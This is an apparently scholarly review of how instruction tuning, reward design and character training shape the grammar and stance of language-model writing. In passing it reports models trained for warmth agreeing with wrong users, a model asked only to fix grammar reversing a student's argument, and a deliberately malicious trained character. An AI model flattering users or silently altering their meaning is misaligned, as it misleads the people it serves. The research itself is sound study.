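A further test suggests that base models don't write entirely like people. The task was to separate human texts from those of one model at a time. A classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature was right only about 75% of the time for the Llama base models. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, was typically right 93–98% of the time, though it too did less well on the base models. Reinhart and colleagues infer that the combinations help tell the texts apart. A base model may therefore use each feature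 about as often as people do but combine the features differently within texts. This matters for multidimensional analysis, which depends on features occurring together.

### The same test with dimension scores

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar task but scored the results on Biber's six dimensions. They tested 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on contemporary British texts and then on Czech ones. Each model was given the first 500 words of a text to continue. The base models received only those words. The tuned models tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it instead of continuing it, so they also received an instruction to continue in the same manner and style for at least five thousand words.

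Human texts also change as they go on. On average, the second parts of the British texts scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the first parts, which means they were more informational. The benchmark uses this natural variation as its unit:

shift = average of (human second part − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

Suppose the human second parts average −5 on the first dimension, a model's continuations average −11, and the standard error is 0.5. The shift is (−5 − (−11)) ÷ 0.5, or 12. Because the formula subtracts the model's score from the human score, a positive shift means the model scored lower, which on this dimension means its text is more informational.

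To get one number per model, the researchers combine the shifts as if they were the sides of a box and calculate the length of the diagonal:

vector length = √(shift₁² + shift₂² + … + shift₆²)

Shifts of 12, 3, −20, 2, 9 and 1 give a length of about 25. A length of zero would mean that the model's average matched the human average on every dimension. The length depends partly on corpus size, because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. Four times as many texts would roughly double every shift, even if the model wrote the same way. The lengths are useful for ranking models on one corpus, but they don't measure how different a reader would find the texts.

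In English, most models moved towards informational language on the first dimension, explicit reference on the third and non-abstract language on the fifth. The second and sixth dimensions, narrative and on-line elaboration, changed little. The third changed most consistently, but its direction needs checking because the paper's list of Biber's dimensions reverses the two ends, so anyone who uses that list to read the signs will get the wrong direction. The counts by Reinhart and colleagues support the direction that Milička and colleagues report, since nominalisations and phrases joined by "and" raise the score for explicit reference. Their finding that GPT-4o used half as many passives also fits the change on the fifth dimension.

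The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 performed best in English, with a vector length comparable to the difference between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the test, did especially well on the third dimension, where most of the others failed, but its shifts on the first, second and fourth were statistically significant. Its training data should contain almost no text by other chatbots, so Milička and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests. They can't rule out such text in Llama's data. Yet Llama's base model did better overall, so contaminated pretraining data is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift.

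Some continuations from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 look like failed outputs. For part of the texts, their scores clustered around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, which is extreme even compared with Biber's official documents, which average −18.1 and −0.2. Continuations of different human texts should not have nearly the same scores, so repetition or some other failure seems a more likely explanation than a preference for bureaucratic prose. These continuations make the average effect of tuning look larger than its effect on a typical text.

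Temperature had no systematic effect, and a model usually had similar profiles at different temperatures. The main exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0. Changing only the system prompt changed the results for the chat version of GPT-3.5 considerably.

### Czech

The Czech test used eight dimensions from an earlier analysis of 137 features. The shifts were much larger than in English. The best model, Claude 3 Opus at temperature 1, had a vector length of nearly 40, about the same as the worst models in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek v3 each had a setting at which it missed the human style on all eight dimensions. Most models wrote text that was more cohesive and more general than the human originals, kept more closely to a single theme, and used fewer forms that address the reader.

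Some of the gap between the languages comes from how it is calculated. Eight shifts of a given size produce a vector about 15% longer than six do. The Czech originals also varied less from one part to the next, which makes a difference of the same size count for more. These effects probably don't explain the whole gap, because several models could not produce usable Czech at all.

Milička and colleagues attribute the weaker Czech results to the small share of Czech in the training data, which is plausible. But neither davinci-002 nor Llama wrote usable Czech, so there was no working base model to compare with the tuned ones. The evidence that tuning causes the shift is therefore limited to English.

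### Do models lack information about registers?

Berber Sardinha's "register deficit" is an explanation based on the training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text without recording each document's register, so a model may never learn what distinguishes a letter from an article. Dentella and colleagues add that ChatGPT is not exposed to the full range of human registers in the proportions that people are, and that social, interactive language is especially scarce in its training data.

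The second point is correct for web text. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a large English web collection in which a classifier had labelled each document by register. The table shows roughly how much text has each main label. The amounts overlap because a document can have several labels.

| Register | Typical documents | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
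| Informational description | encyclopedias, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | news, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | recipes, manuals | 100 |
| Spoken | interviews, speeches | 32 |
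| Lyrical | songs, poems | 20 |

The collection has more than 20 times as much informational description as spoken language, and even the spoken texts are mostly interviews and speeches rather than conversations between friends. Selecting data for quality could worsen this imbalance. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of registers and tested them on common benchmarks, such as science questions. Adding forum discussions or speech to a mixture of descriptions, instructions and opinion lowered the scores. A developer who chooses data by benchmark results therefore has a reason to leave out the most conversational text.

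If this imbalance directly caused the assistant's noun-heavy style, base models should have the style too, because they learn from that data in pretraining. Llama 3's base models mostly lacked it. The same argument applies to the suspicion that assistants sound promotional because the web is full of advertising, since base and tuned models were trained on the same advertisements.

A supporter of the register-deficit account could reasonably object that these results don't prove base models understand registers, because the continuation task could hide the deficit. Five hundred words of a television script show a base model what scripts are like, even if it couldn't write one from the register's name alone. But the tuned models received the same 500 words and still drifted away from the register. They start from the base models' parameters, so they presumably had the same knowledge and either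 lost some of it or stopped using it.

The deficit could also come from the tuning data. A base model learns from forums, novels and scripts, while tuning concentrates on answers to requests. If the example answers come from only a few registers, training on them could teach a model to prefer those registers even when the input is in another. This version of the data explanation fits the results for Llama 3, but it also makes tuning part of the cause.

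### Does the style come from a lack of intent?

Dentella and colleagues also propose a deeper cause. People decide how densely to pack information partly by judging what their readers will understand. In this account, ChatGPT has no communicative needs of its own and cannot infer those of its reader, so it doesn't adjust its density as a person would.

Base models are a problem for this argument because their grammar is closer to people's than that of tuned models, even though they have no more need to communicate. They arguably have less, since nobody has trained them to respond to a reader. Lack of intent therefore can't explain the difference between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3. Dentella and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, a tuned model, so they could not separate the effects of lacking intent from those of tuning.

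A weaker version of the argument is still defensible. A base model may reproduce human grammar because it copies texts whose writers adjusted their language to their readers. Once training rewards something other than close prediction of human text, it may push the model away from those habits, and a model without communicative aims would have nothing to counteract that push. But in that case the rewards determine how the model's language changes, and the lack of communicative aims explains only why nothing prevents the change.

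### Limits of the continuation task

Continuing a text is what a base model learns to do, but it is an unusual request for a tuned model, which has to imitate the text instead of answering as it usually does. Some of the tuned Llama models began with "Here is the continuation of the text". In their benchmark, Milička and colleagues also told the tuned models to write at least five thousand words, which could encourage padding. The base models got no such instruction, so the two kinds of model differed in their instructions as well as their training.

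This weakens the conclusion that tuning makes a model less able to write in human registers, since tuning may only make the model less likely to do so when asked in this way. The conclusion that tuned models share certain habits is more secure. Reinhart and colleagues took classifiers trained on their own corpora and tested them on scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from titles. The classifiers trained on tuned models distinguished these from human abstracts better than chance, although much less accurately than they had classified text from the original corpora. Those trained on the Llama base models did no better than chance. If the habits came only from confusion about a continuation task, they should not have helped to identify abstracts written from a title.

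The task also can't show what tuning does to an assistant's ordinary replies, because a base model has no ordinary replies to compare them with. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes an experimental design that works around this by showing the base model three sample answers before each question. The samples come in two versions, one with lists and other formatting and one without. A researcher can then compare base and tuned models on the same questions and see how much of any difference comes from formatting. The samples still influence the base model's style, so the comparison is fairer but not neutral.

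### Examples, preferences or correct answers?

"Instruction tuning" covers several kinds of training, and comparing the first and last versions of a model can't separate their effects. Developers of open models usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to, for instance, a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Reinhart and colleagues could not test these stages separately because the companies had not described their tuning in enough detail. They suggest that raters' preferences or training tasks such as summarisation might explain the differences between GPT-4o and Llama.

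The early stages play a large role in how predictable a model's text becomes, according to measurements in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). The paper uses the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words a model has at each step. When the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, wrote stories, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. So the stage with the larger effect can differ even within one family of models. A low branching factor also doesn't show which register a model is using, since a model could be just as predictable in casual chat as in an encyclopedia entry.

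Supervised fine-tuning could also pass on the style of earlier assistants, since a model can learn the style of its training examples along with their content. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 2.2 million examples for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 come partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This would help to explain why tuned models from different organisations resemble each other, but it would not explain where the first of these assistants got their style.

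Formatting makes the effect of tuning look larger in some studies. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measures how strongly models amplify 24 features of style. The average for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was 808% before tuning and 10,460% afterwards, but most of the second figure comes from one feature, headings, at 209,675%. Without each version's most extreme feature, the averages would be roughly 410% and 1,800%. The tuned model still departs further from human style, but Biber's features don't include headings, so most of the original gap would not affect the model's position on his dimensions. The base model also differed significantly from human text on 18 of the 24 features, so not every base model is as close to human style as Llama 3.

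### What a penalty on length does to grammar

The clearest experiment on a specific cause comes from Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They suspected that training for correct answers encourages models to save words at the reader's expense. To test this, they took a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and trained it to turn descriptions of events into single English sentences. Every event allowed at least two correct wordings, such as "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife". The first is one token shorter. The reward was:

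reward = 1 if the sentence is correct and well formed, otherwise 0 − λ × number of tokens

Here λ is the penalty for each token. In half of the runs, a second penalty, with strength β, discouraged the model from drifting away from its original habits. For those runs, the theory predicts a simple result at the best possible balance of the two penalties:

log odds of the shorter wording = original log odds + λ × tokens saved ÷ β

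Suppose a model initially uses two wordings equally often. With the experiment's β of 0.04 and a λ of 0.03, being one token shorter adds 0.75 to a wording's log odds, which raises its share from 50% to about 68%. With a λ of 0.1, its share rises to about 92%. A one-token difference can therefore have a large effect on grammar even when both wordings are correct.

In the experiment, the model chose the shorter wordings more often as λ rose. Without the penalty on drift, it chose them almost every time at any value of λ. People vary between such wordings according to context, so the model moved away from human usage, although nobody had told it to write concisely. It also came to prefer shorter wordings in phrases that were not in the training task, such as "sure the door was locked" instead of "sure that the door was locked". Of the four unrelated constructions that the researchers tested,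 only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" changed, and only without the penalty.

This density differs from the informational density of Biber's first dimension. Leaving out "that" raises a text's involved score, and so does avoiding a preposition, as in "gave his wife a gift" instead of "gave a gift to his wife". By these features, the length penalty would make a text look slightly more conversational. The penalty is also unlikely to be the cause of GPT-4o's many participial clauses, which often add an unnecessary comment. Clark and colleagues note that training on human feedback tends to reward longer answers, so they connect the pressure to save words with verifiable rewards instead.

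Their measurements of other models also suggest that tuning has produced more than one style. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and measured features that make text hard to process, such as rare word combinations, three or more nouns in a row, and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). They then translated each sentence into Japanese and back to see whether the same content could be worded more plainly. Translation made most of the features less frequent in the newer models' conversations and coding replies. It changed little in the text from the tuned version of Llama 3.1, whose essays were among the closest to human students' essays on several measures. Yet Reinhart and colleagues had found that its predecessor, Llama 3 Instruct, clearly differed from people in its use of participial clauses and nominalisations,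 so a model can apparently have the noun-heavy style without the newer, compressed one.

In the Olmo 3 family, the difficult features increased from the base model to the Instruct model to the Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Instruct's training branches off after Think's supervised stage, so Instruct is not an earlier version of Think. Because both models finish with the same kind of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, those rewards alone can't explain why Think's language is so much harder. Training the model to reason at length may contribute, and so may the system prompt, which accidentally differed between Think and the other models.

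Later training can also reduce the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. Clark and colleagues point out that developers can reward a model for communicating well, just as they can for correct answers.

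## What does the position show about stance towards the reader?

Tuned models write dense prose, but their scores on Biber's first dimension can't establish whether the assistant keeps its reader at a distance, because the dimension combines how dense the information is, how certain the writer sounds and how much the writer talks to the reader. Counts of individual features are more useful, and they differ sharply by task. In student essays, GPT-4 almost never used "I" or asked a question. When a researcher interviewed ChatGPT, every answer contained an instruction or an invitation to the reader.

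### How grammar expresses stance

In "You should probably repot it", "should" makes the statement advice, "probably" makes it less certain, and "you" addresses the reader. The linguist Ken Hyland sorts such markers by whether they concern the writer or the reader. Four kinds concern the writer. Hedges ("perhaps", "may") reduce the writer's commitment to a claim, boosters ("clearly", "certainly") increase it, attitude markers ("unfortunately", "essential") express a feeling or an evaluation, and self-mentions ("I", "my") refer to the writer. The markers that concern the reader, which Hyland calls engagement markers, include "you", "we" when it means both writer and reader, questions, directives such as "consider", appeals to shared knowledge such as "of course", and personal asides.

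Biber's first dimension covers only some of these. The score rises with "I", "you", questions, verbs of thought, the modals "can", "may", "might" and "could", and a few conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of". "Perhaps" and "probably" do not affect it.

Density itself can affect stance. In "the drug may reduce pain", "may" attaches to a verb, but "the reduction of pain" has no verb and so no obvious place for a hedge. Readers can also dispute a statement more easily than something a noun phrase takes for granted. In *Dense and Disconnected*, Markey, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's texts in two genres with novice and published academic writing. ChatGPT's texts were denser and often "dialogically closed", meaning roughly that they gave a reader no opening to respond.

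### Two replies with nearly the same score

Suppose someone asks why their lemon tree is losing its leaves. Both of these replies are invented, and each has 40 words:

> You're a wonderful gardener. Your lemon tree is healthy, but it needs light in winter. You've got the perfect spot in your sunny kitchen. New leaves will appear within a month. Your tree will reward you with fruit in summer.

> Lemon trees commonly lose leaves. Poor winter light is often the cause, but dry soil is another possible one. A sunny kitchen may help, although the tree might stay bare until late summer, and much depends on its care.

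The first reply is warm and has no doubts. The second never addresses the reader and commits itself to very little. Yet three features of the first dimension, standardised with Biber's means and standard deviations, give them almost the same total:

| Feature | Warm reply: count | z-score | Cautious reply: count | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person pronouns | 6 | 10.2 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Contractions | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.7 |
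| Possibility modals ("may", "might") | 0 | −1.7 | 2 | 12.6 |
| Total | | 10.5 | | 11.2 |

The replies don't differ in the dimension's other grammatical features. Each has four present-tense verbs, twelve nouns, five prepositions, four adjectives before nouns, two forms of "be" as a main verb and one "it". Word length is also nearly equal, and variety of vocabulary is meaningless in a text this short. The adjectives include the compliment "wonderful" and the hedge "possible", which lower the score by the same amount.

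Possibility modals affect the score so much because their rate varies much less between texts than the rate of "you" (standard deviations of 3.5 and 13.8 per 1,000 words). One extra "may" raises the score about as much as four extra uses of "you". No realistic long text has 50 modals per 1,000 words, but smaller changes can cancel out in the same way. If an update added eight uses of "you" per 1,000 words and removed two of "may", the score would stay about the same, but the assistant would sound chattier and more certain.

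### Essays with almost no "I"

The most detailed counts of stance come from Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, and from the same researchers' earlier *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (2024). They compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting, boxing and Britain's relationship with the EU. Each essay was about 500 words long. The researchers searched for 140 stance markers and about 100 engagement markers, then checked every result by hand, so that "may" in the sense of permission, for example, did not count as a hedge. These are the rates per 1,000 words:

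| Marker | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mentions | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| Mentions of the reader | 2.20 | 6.39 |
| Directives | 1.84 | 6.12 |
| Appeals to shared knowledge | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Questions | 0.08 | 1.72 |
| Personal asides | 0 | 1.17 |

ChatGPT used about a third as many stance markers as the students and about a third as many engagement markers. The word "I" occurs once in its 72,819 words and 243 times in the students' 78,060. The students asked 134 questions, while ChatGPT asked six. When ChatGPT referred to the reader, it nearly always used "we", "our" or "us".

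Some of these gaps are less certain than they appear in the table. "Would" alone accounts for more than a third of the students' hedges (599 of 1,659) but only 18 of ChatGPT's 543. Without it, the rates are about 13.6 and 7.2, so the students hedge about twice as much as ChatGPT, not three times as much. The students may have used "would" more partly because of when they wrote. Several describe the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, as unfinished, and people naturally use "would" for plans that have not yet happened. ChatGPT wrote about the same subjects some thirty years later.

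The counts of reader mentions are inconsistent. The students' total is 499, but the separate counts for "we" and "you" forms add up to 799, so the true gap may be nearly fivefold. The line between hedges and boosters is also debatable. Jiang and Hyland count "think" and "believe" as boosters, but many people say "I think" to soften a claim.

Students are not a neutral standard either. They used more stance markers than research articles contain, and Jiang and Hyland suspect that some students overused them through inexperience. ChatGPT used fewer stance markers than research articles contain, but more engagement markers. It looks aloof compared with students, but compared with published academics it is guarded about its own views and fairly attentive to the reader.

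The prompt may have encouraged an impersonal style, but published accounts differ on its wording. In one, the researchers told ChatGPT that it was "an expert in academic writing"; in another, that it was "competent in academic writing". Hyland's later summary, *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* (2026), describes the role as "a competent university-student writer". The difference matters because avoiding "I" suits the role of an expert better than that of a student.

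The pair's other comparisons use the same 290 essays. In *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), Jiang and Hyland studied metadiscourse, the language that organises a text or comments on it, and found ChatGPT's essays well organised but impersonal. In *Does ChatGPT argue like students?* (2024), they counted bundles, three-word sequences that recur often. According to Hyland's summary, ChatGPT used more bundles built on a noun and a preposition, such as "the role of", while students more often used parts of clauses, which can carry an evaluation. Because these studies analyse the same essays, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

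In a separate test, *AI or student writing?* (Goulart, Matte and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's essays, critiques and personal narratives with those of students learning English as a foreign language. ChatGPT's texts were denser, more explicit and less involved, and the students included more personal references. The narratives make the comparison harder to interpret, because students can write about their own lives while the model has to invent experiences.

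Jiang and Hyland attribute the impersonal style to the training data and to next-word prediction. Results for Llama 3's base models suggest tuning is a more likely cause, although nobody has repeated the essay comparison with a base model.

### Approval without a reader

GPT-4's essays contain about half as many attitude markers as the students' essays, which seems to contradict the common impression that models are enthusiastic. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, measured enthusiasm differently. They used the continuation task of Reinhart and colleagues with 12 models, and labelled the emotions in each sentence with a classifier. The classifier was trained on 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled using 28 categories. The table shows the results for academic writing. Columns can total more than 100% because a sentence can have several labels.

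| Label | Human | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88.6% | 73.0% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Approval | 8.3% | 20.1% | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| Admiration | 1.0% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Optimism | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Disapproval | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o expressed almost four times as much approval as the human academics and over five times as much admiration. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, expressed about twice as much approval as the humans but slightly less admiration. These rates can differ a lot between models, so a finding about GPT-4o's enthusiasm may not hold for its successors.

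These results and the essay counts can both be right. A list of attitude markers contains words such as "unfortunately" and "important", while the classifier responds to the wording of a whole sentence. For example, GPT-4o wrote that a combination of research methods is "empowering us to address the pressing environmental and engineering challenges of our time". This is obviously praise, but few of its words would be on a list of markers. The studies also used different human texts, student essays in one and academic writing in the other.

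The classifier treats hedges as neutral, so a neutral score can mean either that a writer expressed no stance or that the writer hedged carefully. For example, it rated a cautious sentence about freezing temperatures, which included "at least" and "usually", as 97% neutral.

The approval is weak evidence of how GPT-4o relates to a user in a chat, and Mansfield and colleagues go too far in presenting it as a measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. GPT-4o was continuing an academic article and approved of its subject matter. No user had offered an opinion for it to agree with, and a writer's opinion of a method can differ from their attitude towards the reader.

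### What disappears when a model edits

Editing is closer to an assistant's daily work than writing essays or continuing texts, and it allows a more direct comparison because the human draft already exists. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

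When the students revised their own work, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. When the models made a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when the researchers asked for only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. In one example, a student wrote that "we are always looking for the 'next thing'", and Gemini replaced this with a "relentless pursuit of technological advancement". The noun "pursuit" replaced the verb "looking", so the phrase no longer needed "we" as a subject.

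The pronoun counts also include words such as "it" and "they", so they only roughly measure the decline in references to the writer and reader. Abdulhai and colleagues found other signs of a change in stance. One student had ended with "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. It also reversed the student's reasoning that the advantages do not outweigh the drawbacks.

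Pronouns became rarer and emotional words more common. Positive words rose by 37–54% in general revisions, and negative words by 24–38%. Biber's first dimension would reflect the drop in pronouns but not the rise in emotional words.

In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o Mini. Essays by those who relied on it heavily had half as many pronouns as essays by people without access. GPT-4o also classified the heavy users' essays as neutral on the question 68.9% more often. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

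### Answers to a person's questions

Facchinetti (2025), in *Interviewing AI*, studied text closer to an assistant's ordinary replies. In a 2022 interview, someone had asked GPT-3 a set of 41 questions about AI, university degrees and careers. On 15 September 2023, Facchinetti put the same questions to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard, and read the answers closely.

The most frequent phrase in ChatGPT's answers was "it is important to", usually followed by a verb such as "consider" or "note". Every answer contained an imperative, and "should" was also common. Facchinetti concludes that ChatGPT behaved like a tutor who leads the way. Bard wrote "I think" and "I hope" and directly answered most yes-or-no questions, and she describes it as a human-like companion. Bing Chat was a detached helper that cited sources and used "it's important to note" mainly to introduce disclaimers.

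By contrast, GPT-4 wrote no imperatives addressed to the reader in Jiang and Hyland's collection of essays, and it rarely used phrases such as "it is vital to consider". How the assistant addresses readers therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

The tutor label is less certain than the use of imperatives. Facchinetti had only one interview with each chatbot and did not know their settings. Many of the questions were about choosing a degree, and a human careers adviser would also tell people to compare courses and consider the cost. Some of ChatGPT's imperatives were offers, such as "feel free to ask", and these sound more like a shop assistant than a tutor, as do the questions about how it could assist further that often ended its answers.

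In *Interpersonal meaning in AI-human conversations*, Zein, Rosa and colleagues (2026) wrote five casual and five academic prompts and analysed GPT-4's replies clause by clause. Both sets of replies consisted mostly of statements, with few questions. The casual replies used more tentative and emotional language, while the academic ones expressed more certainty. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT acted as an equal in casual exchanges and as an expert in academic ones.

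The study covers only ten replies, and the amount of text is uncertain because the abstract gives 86 clauses while the counts for the two sets add up to 79. The researchers also wrote the prompts to elicit either closeness or formality, so the main result is unsurprising. At most, the study shows that GPT-4 responded to the difference, which is still worth knowing because a model that took the same stance towards everyone would not have done so.

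The adjustment need not match what people do. Hu and Zhang's *How AI and Humans Express Comfort Differently* compared ChatGPT's replies with those of Reddit users across eight counselling themes, in a collection of 194,141 words. ChatGPT evaluated people and events more often than the Reddit users did, and its evaluations were mostly approving. The Reddit users' evaluations were more varied, and they often used moral criticism to build closeness with the person in trouble. Someone whose partner has lied to them may find "what a rotten thing to do" more comforting than praise for their courage. ChatGPT's replies were far from impersonal, but they expressed closeness mainly through affirmation.

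### Expert, tutor or servant?

Each of these roles has some support. GPT-4's confident academic replies suggest an expert, and ChatGPT's "should" and "consider" suggest a tutor. The offers of further help suggest a servant, and so does the user setting the task. The roles are also less mutually exclusive than they sound, because each combines who knows more with who decides what happens next.

A pharmacist, for instance, knows more than the customer but works at the customer's request. "Take one with food" and "Is there anything else I can help you with?" are both normal things for a pharmacist to say. A transcript from a pharmacy would therefore have confident statements, imperatives and offers, much like ChatGPT's interview. On this reading, the mixture in an assistant's replies is what one would expect from professional service.

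Feature counts can't show which of these readings is right because the same form can express different stances. "Compare the fees" and "feel free to ask" are both imperatives, but the first directs the reader's work and the second offers the assistant's help. A writer who never uses "I" may be expressing the authority of an institution or the self-effacement of a servant. A writer may end a reply with a question to check whether the reader has understood, as a teacher would, or to ask for the next order. A researcher would have to sort imperatives by who is supposed to act and who benefits, and questions by the kind of answer they invite.

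Hedges are also ambiguous. Bing Chat's warning that some degrees "may not be suitable for everyone" protects the speaker more than it expresses doubt. A shortage of hedges doesn't prove arrogance, because some statements need none. Judging whether an assistant hedges too little requires checking how often its confident statements are wrong, as well as analyzing its grammar.

A better test would compare an assistant's replies with transcripts of people in known roles, such as tutors, pharmacists and help-desk staff, answering similar questions. It should include what happens after the user objects, which single replies don't show. A tutor who is right will normally explain the point again, while someone who mainly wants to please may give way. Training for warmth may change the result.

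## What does character training change?

Character training can thoroughly change an assistant's manner while leaving most of its abilities intact. Researchers still mostly have to infer how far it moves the assistant on Biber's dimensions, and the most direct evidence comes from changing the system prompt, not from training. They have studied training for warmth more closely, because models trained to sound like a friend also made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

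### From a list of traits to a trained model

Developers usually start from a document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which lists the behaviour OpenAI wants from its models. Maiya and colleagues describe an open method for training a model from such a document.

Maiya and colleagues wrote eleven constitutions that each describe a speaker in the first person, whereas Anthropic's 2023 constitution contained instructions for comparing two answers, in the form "Choose the response which is more...". The eleven characters include sarcastic, remorseful, nonchalant, mathematical and loving assistants, as well as a deliberately malicious one. They trained each character into three small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

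The first stage, in which the model learns from a teacher's answers, uses direct preference optimisation. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, supplies the "chosen" answers, and the model in training supplies the "rejected" ones. The main part of the training objective is:

loss = −log σ(β × (change in log probability of the chosen answer − change in log probability of the rejected answer))

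Both changes are measured relative to the model before training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With the researchers' β of 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the chosen answer's log probability rises by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 10, the loss drops to 0.13.

An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so any regular difference between the two sets of answers can help reduce the loss. If the chosen answers tend to have "it's" where the rejected ones have "it is", the model can learn that too. The two sets also have different authors. GLM 4.5 Air has habits of its own, and a model trained on its answers may pick up some of them along with the sarcasm or the affection. Comparing Biber features before and after training would therefore require a control model, trained on GLM's answers without any constitution.

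In the second stage, the model answers ten prompts about its character 1,000 times each and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. One prompt asks for a long biography in the style of Wikipedia, and the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stands for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts teaches the model details that are not in the constitution.

Later work adds other stages. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training on synthetic documents, then on answers written with access to the constitution, then by reinforcement learning with a judge that scores answers against the constitution. One rule in the constitution requires the model to prefer certain cheeses. The model already partly followed rules such as honesty, so a preference it had no reason to hold shows more clearly how much it learned from the constitution. A study of register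 could use an arbitrary grammar rule, such as never using contractions, for the same purpose.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) distinguishes a statement about character, such as "I am risk-averse", from a rule tied to a situation, such as "Whenever X, I do Y". A statement about character doesn't mention a situation, so the model can't tell from it when to tone the trait down. Gemma began to improve only after about two million tokens of training.

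A model can pick up habits from fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned assistants on sets of 8,000 stories, half about one type of character and half about a rival type. In some of the stories, each type responded to a particular event with a distinctive behaviour. When one type was helpful and the other dismissive, the trained assistant showed the helpful character's behaviour in about 50% of its responses and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The pattern recurred when one of the behaviours was talking like a pirate, so an assistant can pick up a manner of speaking from stories as well as a choice of action.

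### How deep the new character goes

To measure the change in character, Maiya and colleagues gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. GLM 4.5 Air judged from the reply which trait the model had picked. The researchers calculated a score for each trait from 25,000 such choices with Elo, the chess rating system.

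Before training, Qwen favoured methodical and formal replies, Llama was more often colloquial, and Gemma was unusually excitable. The average correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. If formality and colloquialism show up in the models' grammar as they do in people's, the models should also have moved closer together on Biber's first dimension, though that is an inference. Some of the convergence may come from using GLM 4.5 Air both to teach all three models and to judge their choices.

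The new manner was hard to undo. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the second reply. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama after both stages of training and 0.79 after the first stage alone. Models given a character only by a system prompt often reverted to the standard helpful assistant when a user told them to stop playing a role.

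Maiya and colleagues report that character training had little effect on general ability, except with the malicious character, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the character devoted to human flourishing. Both drops are several times the standard error of about one percentage point. With the loving character, Llama's score barely changed and Gemma's rose slightly, so the decline did not occur in every model.

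The classifier's success shows that the characters write differently, but not which features it relied on. The nonchalant character would probably score higher than the mathematical one on the first dimension, since casual speech uses more contractions and short words. This would be fairly easy to check, because the researchers released the models and training data, with restricted access to the riskier characters. Anyone could have one model answer the same requests in several characters, then count the features.

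### A longer system prompt for GPT-3.5

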